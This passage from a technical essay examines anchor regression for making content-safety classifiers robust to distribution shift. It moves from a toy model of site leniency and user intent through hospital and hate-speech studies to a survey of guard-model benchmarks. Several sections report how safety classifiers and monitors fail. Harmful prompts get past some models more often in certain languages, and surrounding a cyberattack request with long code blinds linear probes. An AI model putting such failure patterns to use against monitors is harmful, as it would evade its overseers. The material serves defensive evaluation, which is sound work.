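The second row could describe a new site that attracts people with worse intentions. Anchor regression helps there because A was a stand-in for intent, which is what changed. It has the lower error of the two methods once intent shifts by more than about 0.8. In the third row, users write more roughly for an unrelated reason, such as a switch to voice messages. Leniency carried no information about such a change, and the larger coefficient increases the error. The last row describes users with worse intentions who write no more aggressively than anyone else. Both methods then grade posts 2 points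 too low on average, and no choice of γ can prevent it.

At γ = 5 the criterion equals 1.75, and part of its interpretation still holds. The quantile result that Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove for Gaussian data needs no causal model, so it holds for an endogenous anchor too. If we group posts from the training population by the leniency of their site, the expected squared error is at most 1.75 for about 97.5% of the values of A. The result covers only posts from sites that people chose in the same way as in the training population.

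It doesn't show what would happen if a company changed a site's rules. On a site that is 4 points more lenient, users' intentions are 2 points worse on average. But in this model, if the company relaxes the rules by 4 points for its existing users, their intentions stay the same and least squares remains the better predictor. The data would look identical if leniency caused bad intent, but then the same change would produce the results in the second row of the table.

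Londschien and colleagues tried diagnosis codes as an anchor on hospital data. These codes are endogenous for a similar reason, because a patient's condition determines the code. A company using any such anchor has to ask whether the next population will differ in the hidden cause that the anchor reflects or in something else.

### The user population as an unrecorded anchor

We can also treat H as the anchor in this example. Nothing influences H, so it meets the condition, but the company hasn't recorded it. A is a noisy measurement, or proxy, of H. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies anchor regression in this situation. For a safety classifier, the unrecorded anchor could be the makeup of the user population, and the proxies could be region, account age or interface language.

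With one proxy, the guarantee still holds but covers fewer shifts. In one dimension, if the anchor has variance 1, the robustness set contains every new population whose average squared anchor value is at most

1 + (γ − 1)ρ

where the reliability ρ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. If the company had recorded the anchor itself, ρ would be 1 and the limit would be γ. In the example, half the variance of A comes from H, so ρ = 0.5 and the limit for γ = 5 is 3. A population whose intent has mean 2 and variance 1 has an average squared value of 5, which is outside this set but exactly at the limit for a recorded anchor.

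| What the company uses, with γ = 5 | Limit | Coefficient b | Error when intent shifts by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor (least squares) | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| One proxy with reliability 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 2.21 |
| One proxy with reliability 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| The anchor itself, or two suitable proxies | 5 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

A company that knew the proxy's reliability could compensate with a larger γ. In the example, γ = 9 with one proxy gives the same predictor as γ = 5 with the anchor. But Oberst and colleagues prove that the features, the label and a single proxy generally don't determine the reliability, so different reliabilities fit the same data but require different predictors. If the company assumed a reliability of 0.8 when the true value was 0.5, it would set γ to 6 and reach a limit of only 3.5 instead of 5.

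With several anchor dimensions, knowing the amount of noise may not help, because one γ enlarges the set of covered shifts in every direction. Suppose region measures one difference between populations precisely and account age measures another poorly. A γ large enough for the second would be too large for the first. Oberst and colleagues simulated a case in which one anchor shifted the causes of the label and another, measured with more noise, shifted the label's effects. The single-proxy method relied more on the effects, because the noise made them look more stable than they were.

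One proxy is enough in the limit of very large γ. Under mild conditions, the residuals are uncorrelated with the proxy exactly when they are uncorrelated with the anchor, so using either one gives the same predictor (b = 1 in the example). A company that wants protection only against moderate shifts needs more information.

A second proxy can supply it. With proxies W and Z and residual r, Oberst and colleagues replace the average square of the predictable part of the residual, in one dimension, by

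E[rW] E[rZ] / E[WZ]

The noise in W doesn't affect E[WZ], because it is unrelated to Z, and the same holds the other way round. In the example, the expression equals (1 − b)², just as it would if the company had recorded H. The criterion then equals the worst-case error over the full robustness set. This requires the following conditions:

- The linear causal model holds, and the unrecorded anchor is exogenous.
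- Each proxy is a linear function of the anchor plus noise.
- The noise in W, the noise in Z, the anchor and the noise in the other equations are all independent of each other.
- W and Z each have as many dimensions as the anchor, and each responds to every direction in which the anchor varies.

Data from a live product can violate any of these conditions. Region and interface language are both misleading for people who live abroad, so their errors are correlated. If the covariance between the two errors were 0.5 in the example, the limit for γ = 5 would fall from 5 to about 3.7, and if the errors were identical, the second proxy would add nothing.

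Account age has a different weakness, which is that moderation can affect it. When a moderator bans someone who then opens a new account, the age of that account reflects what the person wrote earlier. Its measurement error is then related to the person's wording and intent, so the formula no longer removes it. Past moderation also helps determine which users remain, so the population itself has an incoming arrow in the causal graph, which better measurement cannot remove.

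The condition on dimensions is hard to meet because user populations differ in many ways at once, including age, dialect, purpose and experience. Two single-number proxies can handle one such difference if both measure it. If region instead reflects dialect and account age reflects experience, the pair works like one noisy two-dimensional proxy and cannot provide the full robustness set.

Oberst and colleagues also propose targeted anchor regression, for companies that know roughly how the next population will differ. It takes an expected mean and variance for the anchor and minimizes the error for that population. If the company in the example knew that average intent would rise by 2, it could keep the least-squares coefficient of 0.5 and add 1 to every prediction, and the error would stay at 1.5. If the anchor is unrecorded, the method again requires two proxies, and the company has to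 estimate their averages in the new population. Those averages are informative only if the proxies measure the same thing there. Account age, for example, doesn't indicate how experienced users are on a product that launched last month, because every account is new.

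## What happened when anchor regression was tried on real data

Real data rarely meet all the conditions of Theorem 1, so only tests can show whether anchor regression helps in practice. Researchers have tested it on data about bike rentals, house prices and hospital patients, but none of these tests involved a safety classifier.

### Bike rentals and house prices

In the original paper, Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The model predicted the square root of each count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Weather explains only part of the demand, so some days are much harder to predict than others. The date was the anchor, so each day was an environment.

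They split the data into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. They measured the 90% quantile of the daily errors, meaning the value that the error stays below on nine days in ten. With γ of about 2, anchor regression lowered this quantile by about 10% compared with least squares. But they picked this γ by its results on the test days, so someone choosing γ in advance might gain less.

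The Gaussian quantile formula was also inaccurate in this test. It gives γ = 2.7 for the 90% quantile and 0.004 for the 5% quantile, while the best values on the bike data were about 2 and 0.35. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against choosing γ by this formula. They recommend cross-validation instead, holding out whole days and picking the γ with the lowest error at the chosen quantile.

Kook and colleagues tested their likelihood-based version of anchor regression on house prices in 506 census tracts in and around Boston. They treated the 92 towns as environments and left out each one in turn. Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End were the hardest to predict, and a stronger penalty improved predictions for them up to a point. Predictions for most other towns got worse, a trade-off Kook and colleagues had expected.

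Some of the improvement may have come from wider predictions. The dataset caps prices at $50,000, and all three tracts in Beacon Hill are at the cap. The penalized models predicted a broader range of prices there, with more probability above the cap. A model that accounted for the cap seemed to predict the three hard towns better, and the penalty helped that model slightly less.

Climate researchers have also used anchor regression. *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) reports that it had lower errors than ridge regression, a standard penalized method, in some experiments.

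### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien and colleagues carried out a much larger test, with about 400,000 intensive-care patients and 10 million observations from three continents. Their models had four tasks, two about the kidneys and two about circulation:

- predict the logarithm of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, 24 hours ahead
- predict whether acute kidney injury will begin within 48 hours
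- predict the logarithm of lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, 4 hours ahead
- predict whether circulatory failure will begin within 8 hours

Each model used 100 to 200 features that summarize a patient's recent measurements and treatments. In the main experiments, the anchor was the database a patient came from. Londschien and colleagues used three databases only for testing, because they expected the patients included or the measurements missing to make these differ most from the rest. They also tested on each of the six core databases after training on the other five.

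The table shows how much a γ above 1 reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine. The boosted trees are the anchor boosting models described earlier.

| Database | Patients | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 US hospitals (eICU) | 188,257 | about 1% | minor |
| Boston, 2008–2022 (MIMIC-IV) | 65,204 | none reported | none reported |
| Switzerland (HiRID) | 33,586 | about 1% | none reported |
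| Boston, 2001–2008 (MIMIC-III) | 27,337 | about 1% | minor |
| Salzburg (SICdb) | 21,403 | none reported | 1–3% |
| Amsterdam (AUMCdb) | 19,993 | none reported | none reported |
| *Testing only:* 12 hospitals around Chicago (NWICU) | 22,969 | about 1% | none reported |
| *Testing only:* Chinese children's hospital (PICdb) | 12,565 | about 3% | 1–3% |
| *Testing only:* Zigong, China, suspected infections | 2,583 | none reported | 1–3% |

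Amsterdam and the newer Boston records gained from neither method. Switzerland and Chicago gained only with boosted trees, and Salzburg and Zigong showed a clear gain only with the linear model. A gain with one type of model is therefore weak evidence of a gain with another type on the same target.

For acute kidney injury, Londschien and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall over all thresholds. The penalty improved this score for boosted trees by about 1% on some targets and about 4% at the children's hospital. On the lactate and circulatory failure tasks, the penalty also helped on only some targets, often among the three used only for testing.

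The area depends only on how a model ranks patients within a database. Adding the same amount to every score would correct a mean residual but leave the ranking unchanged, so the penalty must have done more than correct the average risk. But the area doesn't show whether a threshold chosen at the old hospitals would raise a tolerable number of alarms at a new one.

Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the results are positive. They still call the results a rare success, because many other methods for adapting models to new hospitals had barely improved on simple baselines.

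### What a 1% gain is worth

A 1% reduction in error is small compared with the differences in error between databases, since some hospitals' patients are harder to predict. To make the gains easier to interpret, Londschien and colleagues converted them into numbers of local patients. They trained models only on patients from the target database, starting with 25 and gradually increasing the number, and drew 20 random samples at each size. They looked for the size at which the median local model matched the anchor model trained elsewhere.

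On this scale, the best anchor models were worth about twice as many local patients as models without the penalty in four cases: boosted trees on the older Boston records, and linear models on eICU, Salzburg and Zigong. For example, if a model without the penalty matched one trained on 1,000 local patients, the anchor model would match one trained on about 2,000. The percentages are small because errors fall slowly as a local training set grows.

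The study also cites earlier work on intensive-care data in which quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data. If that also held for these models, the penalty would in those cases help about as much as quadrupling the external data, which costs far more than changing a training criterion.

Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method helps most on the targets that differ most from the training data, but the support for this depends on how the gain is measured. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor models there, so the benefit of the penalty was equivalent to only a small number of patients. Measured in equivalent patients, one of the clearest gains was on the older Boston records, which come from the same hospital as the newer ones in the training data.

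### Diagnosis codes as anchors

Hospital staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, based on the patient's condition, so the codes are endogenous and Theorem 1 does not cover them as anchors.

Londschien and colleagues compared this anchor with three others in predicting lactate: the database, the database combined with details such as ward and year of admission, and the patient's identity. With each of the four anchors, some γ above 1 reduced the linear model's error for Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital. Boosted trees gave similar but noisier results, and results for the other three tasks were also similar. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that anchor regression tolerates some violations of exogeneity and is more widely useful than its theory suggests.

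One possible explanation is that diagnosis codes stand in for the severity or type of illness, as a site's leniency stood in for its users' intent in the earlier example. If the new hospitals differed mainly in how sick their patients were, the codes would have indicated the right kind of shift.

The study didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, such an anchor can also make predictions worse. In the earlier example, a larger γ increased the error when only the wording changed. A hospital with similar patients but different measuring equipment could produce the same result.

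Diagnosis codes are also a noisy record of illness. Oberst and colleagues' result on noisy proxies implies that a γ of 10 covers fewer shifts with these codes as the anchor than it would with the illness itself.

The codes may also partly identify the database. The Amsterdam and Swiss databases have no codes, and the other four core databases each have 135 to 207 categories. If hospitals differ in how they assign codes, the codes contain some of the same information as the database name. The gains would then be weaker evidence that endogeneity is harmless.

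In the original paper, Rothenhäusler and colleagues had already looked for associations between genes that recur across 13 human tissues. Some of their anchors were factors computed partly from the gene measurements, and they noted that these were not strictly exogenous. Ranking associations by how stable their coefficients were across values of γ still made the top-ranked ones more likely to recur in other tissues. The test did not measure whether predictions were accurate in a new tissue.

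The hospital result covers four related tasks, and no theorem explains when an endogenous anchor will help. The data also contain no adversary, because patients don't alter their blood values to avoid an alarm the way users may alter their wording to evade a safety classifier.

### Choosing γ without labels from the target

The gains reported above are for values of γ that worked well on the target, but a company entering a new market has to choose γ before it has labels from that market. Londschien and colleagues tried leaving out one training database at a time and choosing the γ with the lowest average error on the databases left out.

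Choosing γ by leaving out a database usually gave a value between 1 and 4. The researchers consider that reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most dissimilar ones. Leaving out a database measures how well a model copes with the differences among the training databases, and the next hospital may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

The average logarithm of creatinine, for example, is between 0.12 and 0.27 in the six core databases but −0.38 at the children's hospital. When databases are weighted by sample count, as in the study's penalty, the hospital's average is about 15 times as far from the training mean as a training database's average typically is. The robustness set can include a shift this large only if γ is more than 200. Zigong's average of 0.05 requires a γ of about 20. Both values are minimums, because the two hospitals may also differ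 in directions that no γ covers.

Choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case error, instead of the lowest average error, seems closer to the aim of anchor regression. But as with GroupDRO, the database with the largest error may just have the noisiest data. The quantile approach from the bike test needs many environments, and the bike data covered two years of days. A quantile of errors from only five or six databases means little, and most companies will have a similarly small number of platforms.

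A company could also choose γ from a guess about the size of the next shift, but in the hospital study the best γ depended on another setting too. The study's linear models included a conventional penalty, with strength λ, that shrinks coefficients toward zero. When λ was ten times as large, the best γ was about a tenth as large, so for the same new hospital it would fall from 40, for example, to about 4.

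Theorem 1 contains no λ, so γ can no longer be interpreted simply as a squared shift size once a model includes this second penalty. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for the pattern. They saw nothing comparable for boosted trees when they varied tree number and depth.

### Three regimes of local data

Even a few labeled patients from the target can make these choices easier. Londschien and colleagues compared using the external model unchanged, refitting it on local data, and training only on local data.

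For linear models, refitting means choosing the coefficients b that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)² + c‖b − b_source‖²

where the sum runs over the local data and b_source contains the coefficients of the external model. A large c keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones, and a small c lets the local data determine them. For boosted trees, refitting keeps every split and changes only the values in the leaves. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and one estimated from local patients, and a leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Cross-validation on the local patients chooses these weights as well as γ, so the company no longer has to guess how far away the target is.

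The best option depends on the number of local patients:

1. With very few, the external model works best unchanged, because refitting mostly adds noise.
2. With more, refitting the external model works best.
3. With many, a model trained only on local data is at least as good, and the external data no longer help.

For five of the core databases, the external model performed about as well as a model trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and external data stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The upper end of that second range is partly extrapolated, since only two of the nine databases have more than 50,000 patients. At the children's hospital, the external model predicted creatinine or lactate only about as well as a model trained on 100 local patients.

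Salzburg turned out to be about as dissimilar as Chicago, even though Londschien and colleagues had grouped it with the core databases. Even people who know the data well find it difficult to judge in advance which targets are unusual.

### From hospitals to moderation

The hospital features have much more stable meanings than words do. A lactate level of 2 mmol/l is the same quantity in Boston and Salzburg. The labels are also more uniform, because Londschien and colleagues applied common definitions based on laboratory values, vital signs and treatments, with adjustments for databases that rarely recorded some of these. Moderation labels come from different rules and reviewers, so a safety classifier probably faces more concept shift than these models did. The gains of 1% to 4% are therefore a poor guide to what the penalty would achieve in moderation.

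Hospitals also obtain outcomes more easily than platforms do, because a later blood test shows whether a prediction was right, usually within hours or days, while a post needs a reviewer. But hospital labels can also be selective, because doctors decide which patients get tested and hospitals differ in how often they test. Outcomes are also more common in some databases than in others. Circulatory failure is the correct label for 1.2% of samples from the children's hospital and 17.8% of those from eICU. Some harms on online platforms are far rarer than 1.2%, which makes the penalty and any local validation less precise.

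One result is encouraging for companies with few platforms. Six databases can show at most five directions of shift, and the models had 100 or more features, yet the penalty still helped on several new targets. Some of the differences between hospitals must have either followed directions already seen in the six databases or mattered little to the predictions. The same was not true in the gene-expression experiment described earlier, and a text embedding with 768 coordinates leaves more room than the hospital features for harmful shifts in new directions.

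The order of the three regimes should also hold for moderation, because it follows from a general trade-off between a little relevant data and a lot of less relevant data. The numbers that separate the regimes won't carry over, since a post is not equivalent to a patient, so a company would have to measure them with its own labels. On a platform that differs from the others as much as the children's hospital differed from the other databases, a small set of local labels could help more than the choice of γ.

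## How safety classifiers hold up across languages, products and platforms

Some safety classifiers lose almost no accuracy on populations they weren't trained on, while others miss nearly every harmful message. Anchor regression could help only with losses caused by an added shift in a direction already present in the training data. Most published tests measure only accuracy, which doesn't show what kind of shift occurred, but how researchers built the data often rules out some kinds.

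Most of these tests report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 also depends on how common harmful content is. The earlier classifier, which catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, has an F1 of 0.71 when 10% of posts are abusive and 0.24 when 1% are. This makes F1 scores hard to compare across populations with different shares of harmful content.

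### Languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models, in ten African languages. They started from questions that experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question, and other models generated one conversation that complied with the policy and one that broke it. The researchers then machine-translated everything and discarded poor translations. The table gives the guard models' F1 scores.

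| Guard model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

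Seven of the eight classifiers lost between 0.06 and 0.35 in F1 when the conversation changed language. Translation doesn't change the correct verdict, so apart from translation errors, concept shift (a change in how the label depends on the content) can explain little of this loss. The loss probably comes from a shift in a new direction, because the language was rare or absent in training. We can't tell from F1 whether the new language moved every conversation's representation by the same amount.

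The last column matters for classifiers that take a written policy as input. Translating the policy as well lowered the largest model's score by another 0.30, although the meaning of the policy and the conversation had not changed. The policy text is therefore another input that can shift.

A translated benchmark leaves out rules that exist only in one region. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, extracted rules from 17 regional regulatory documents and generated examples directly in each of 13 language settings. Language and rules change together across these settings, so a lower score in one could come from either. The French and Canadian French settings come closest to changing the rules while keeping the language the same.

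Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured the safety of whole chat models instead of classifiers, but their analysis bears directly on whether a change of language is additive. They put 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations, which were 16 base models at various sampling settings. For model j, prompt i and language L, they write the log-odds of a safe response as

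αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]

Here θⱼ is the model's general robustness and δⱼL is its adjustment for the language. βᵢ is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γL is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt. (This γ is unrelated to the anchor strength.) τᵢL is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, and αᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If every τᵢL were zero and every αᵢ were equal, changing the language would shift a model's log-odds by the same amount on every prompt.

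Zhang and colleagues found large values of τᵢL for some prompts, often ones about physical harms such as theft and weapons, even though their estimation method pulls these values toward zero. A common shift therefore accounts for only part of the effect. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τᵢL.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, safety was weaker in English than in low-resource languages (those with little training data). These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five, so they represent only a few base models. Attacks on Grok succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok failed to understand the question in only 2.2% of its responses, which explains little of this gap. A company that has tested a model only in English can't assume that the model is safest in English.

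### Products

Google DeepMind has tested classifiers for Gemini on several changes that occur in live products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input, so it adds very little computation. The harmless training data included traffic from one Google product, and the test data included coding prompts from another.

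The classifiers wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of those coding prompts. That suggests the change of product did little harm, but the researchers had set the probes' thresholds using other prompts from the second product. A company launching a new product would not yet have such prompts.

A change in prompt length hurt performance far more. The training prompts were short, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments) because the researchers had surrounded each request with computer code.

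| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on averaged activations | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, keeping the highest score | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Surrounding an attack with code doesn't shift the linear probe's input additively, even though the probe is a linear layer on an embedding, the kind of model that seems best suited to anchor regression. The probe weights all tokens equally, so a 500-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens supplies 0.06% of the average. The extra code shrinks the difference between harmful and harmless prompts almost to zero, and no value of γ can restore it. The attention probe learns its weights, but the surrounding code can dilute the signal there too.

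Training on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the training resources. The windowed probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts because it uses the score of its highest-scoring window, which doesn't depend on how much harmless text surrounds the attack. Knowing how the shift affected the score was enough to design a probe that largely avoided the problem.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a move from chat to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The starting model, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, had an F1 between 0.66 and 0.86 on eight tests with chat prompts and replies. Its F1 was 0.10 on logs of agents' actions, and 0.04 and 0.57 on two tests of compliance with supplied policies. Format, rules and subject matter all differ between these tests, so the scores can't separate a new direction from concept shift.

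The training data that Pham and colleagues built could test whether a change of format is additive, meaning that it shifts the embedding of every case by the same vector. They wrote each of 1,000 cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents, aiming to preserve the safety question. One could subtract the prompt's embedding from the agent log's embedding for each case and compare the differences. Their plots of the original model's embeddings show the unfamiliar formats scattered, with safe and unsafe cases mixed. This is weak evidence against a common shift, because two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances.

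Differences between fields of use can be just as large. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models in eight fields, using rules from each field's policy documents. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.84 on cybersecurity and between 0.62 and 0.66 on three kinds of social media, but 0.05 on rules from the EU AI Act. The older Llama Guard 2 had 0.48 on the AI Act, so a newer version can be much worse in a particular field.

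Concept shift probably explains much of the AI Act result. Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.8% of the violations, which would make sense if its harm categories leave out most of what the Act restricts. Topic and style also change, and the benchmark doesn't vary them separately. The similar scores on the three kinds of social media are more encouraging, but language models generated the examples and may have made the platforms look more alike than they are.

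Tests on generated text may also overstate how well classifiers work on human writing. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that for most of the hate speech detectors it tested, F1 was at least 0.1 lower on human posts than on generated text. The human posts come from a separate dataset with its own labels, so writing style may not be the only cause. Scores from all the guard-model tests above that use generated conversations could be inflated in the same way.

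### A shared task with one training language

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a shared task in which several teams trained systems on the same data to judge whether an AI system's written reasoning was safe, and the organizers scored them on a separate test set. The training examples were in a single language and averaged 40 to 56 steps, while the test examples were in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps.

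The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for the safe class and the F1 for the unsafe class.

| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

XLM-RoBERTa was the best of the three in validation but not on the test. Condrey's final system asked a large language model whether the original question was harmful and searched the answer for refusals in 22 languages. It scored 0.66, while the winning team scored 0.75.

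This is the clearest example of a shift in a new direction. With one training language, a language anchor has only one value, so its column in the shift matrix adds nothing to the robustness set. Anchor regression would give the same result as least squares for every γ. Length and format changed too, and the scores don't show how much each change contributed or rule out concept shift.

A companion task, identifying whether a person or an AI system had written a solution, shows such a shift in a single feature. The phrase "Final Answer", one of the strongest signals in training, appeared as a marker in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

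### Hate speech on four platforms

*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* trained detectors on one platform at a time and tested them on all four in the study: Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The comparison below averages the paper's macro-F1 scores separately for the four tests on the training platform and the 12 tests on other platforms.

| Detector | Same platform | Other platforms |
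|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| HateXplain | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

CATCH, the study's own method, splits the representation of a post into one part that predicts which group the post targets and another that predicts whether the post is hateful. This relies on the assumption that the targets of hate vary between platforms while the signs of hate stay the same. CATCH scored highest in 11 of the 12 transfers, but compared with HateBERT, it scored 0.08 lower on familiar platforms and about 0.05 higher on new ones. Anchor regression similarly gives up some performance on familiar data to do better on new data.

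The four datasets also differ in who labelled them and how. For Reddit, the researchers converted a continuous severity score into labels using a cutoff of 0.5, while the Gab and Twitter posts came with hate labels from a single earlier dataset. Gab and Twitter are therefore the cleanest pair to compare, because different labelling schemes can't explain the losses between them. HateBERT trained on Gab scored 0.63 on Twitter, compared with 0.86 for a version trained on Twitter, and the loss in the other direction was similar.

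Hateful posts make up 75.5% of the Gab data and 26.5% of the Twitter data, which may explain part of the differences in results between platforms. The targeted groups also differ, so the shift could be in a new direction. The study can't test whether the shift is additive in the training data, because each detector was trained on only one platform. Anchor regression with platform as the anchor needs training data from at least two.

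In this 2023 study, GPT-4 averaged 0.65 when given a few examples from each platform, almost the same as CATCH's average on new platforms.

Later causal detectors have mostly addressed other kinds of change. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 hate speech study tested transfer between openly hateful posts and posts that express hate through irony or stereotypes. Their method averaged 0.815 when trained on open hate and tested on indirect hate. HateWATCH, an earlier causal method, scored 0.94 on one dataset and 0.63 on another in the same direction. These results concern style, so they don't show how any of the methods would perform on a new platform.

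### Invariant risk minimization on toxic comments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a relative of anchor regression that looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, developers multiply all the scores by a common factor and ask whether changing that factor would lower the loss in any single environment. For logistic regression, the penalty for an environment is the square of the average of

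(p − y)f

where f is the score, p the predicted probability and y the label. The anchor penalty uses the average of y − p, without the factor f. IRM can therefore respond when a feature's coefficient differs between platforms even if no average does. In the earlier example of a slur that one community has reclaimed, the anchor penalty was always zero. The squared-error version of the IRM penalty is zero in both groups only if the model ignores the word.

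*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) tested IRM on Civil Comments, a large set of comments from news sites. The two training environments were built so that comments about a particular group were mostly toxic and other comments mostly harmless. This pattern held for 80% of comments in one environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. The classifier was a logistic layer on frozen sentence embeddings. The table gives accuracy in the test environment.

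| Comments about | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with mental illness or intellectual disabilities | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM lost 3 to 6 points in the training environments. Even with its gains, it fell well short of the roughly 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a classifier unaffected by the reversal. They chose the settings of both methods partly by accuracy in the test environment, so a company without test labels might do worse.

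The stable feature IRM had learned was probably comment length. In a further test, IRM reached 62.3% on average when the researchers added up the word vectors in each comment. When they averaged the vectors, which removes information about length, it fell to 50%, no better than chance. Adragna and colleagues warn that length would be less useful on Twitter, which limits it.

This experiment's design creates concept shift for a classifier that relies on mentions of a group. Anchor regression would have had almost nothing to penalize, because half the comments in each environment were toxic and half were about the group, so neither proportion changed between environments. The average embedding would have shifted only if toxicity affected the wording of comments about the group differently from the wording of other comments.

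### Group reweighting

Later work on Civil Comments focused on the groups that classifiers served worst. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, divides the comments into 16 overlapping groups by which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic. GroupDRO, trained to minimize the larger of its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, had 90.2% accuracy overall and 69.1% in the worst of the 16 groups. The simpler method of sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often gave 69.2% in the worst group.

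Later studies used GroupDRO with more detailed groups. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that GroupDRO had a clear advantage in the worst group when no noise was added to the labels, while ordinary training remained competitive with IRM. But *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested on 72 groups, including comments that mention two identities, and found lower worst-group accuracy for every method, including GroupDRO. GroupDRO's protection did not fully extend to combinations that the training groups had left out.

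Researchers still use the benchmark. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), one classifier was correct on only 44.0% of harmless comments that mention Black people.

These results cover changes in the mix of comments within one source. They don't measure transfer to another platform, and they can't show whether a word means something else there. The groups would also make poor anchors because they depend on the text and the label.

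### Broader training data

Several of the largest improvements came from adding examples of the new conditions to the training data. Pham and colleagues' experiment lets us compare this approach directly with a more elaborate method. The table shows average results across their three tests on unfamiliar formats and policies. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

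| Training | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary training on the five formats | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| The same data with both extra losses | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The first extra loss brings the representations of the same case in different formats closer together, and the second penalizes misplaced confidence. Ordinary training accounted for 0.32 of the total gain of 0.45. The extra losses still helped, especially for anyone who sets thresholds by confidence, but they require the same case in several formats, which is much more information than a platform name.

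Broader data also helped hate speech detectors. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) supplemented human-labelled data with web text labelled by several language models. The macro-F1 of a one-billion-parameter model rose by 0.05 to 0.15 on each of the six datasets for which the paper lists results, including a rise from 0.58 to 0.67 on one of them.

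Developers can extend a safety classifier to new languages by translating their existing training data. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 13 well-resourced languages, chosen to represent clusters that together contain 100 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers 46 languages and includes harmful and harmless examples in each, because a model trained on a language mainly through attacks may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of an attack. Translation adds directions of shift to the training data, but it doesn't add local rules or local uses of a word.

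Xin and colleagues instead detect drift and retrain on selected recent examples. Anchor regression itself depends on broader data, since its penalty has no effect without labelled data from several platforms. It is unclear whether the penalty helps enough to justify using it once a company has those data.

### The missing test of anchor regression

No published study appears to test anchor regression on content-safety or misuse data. The hospital study is the largest test of the method on a classification task, and Adragna and colleagues' IRM experiment is the closest to a content-safety test in its data and model. Existing hate speech collections are a poor substitute for a direct test because they differ in how researchers chose and labelled the posts.

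A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect posts from 12 platforms, with at least 2,000 random posts from each. At that size, chance differences between platform averages barely matter, and a nominal γ of 50 acts like one of about 49.
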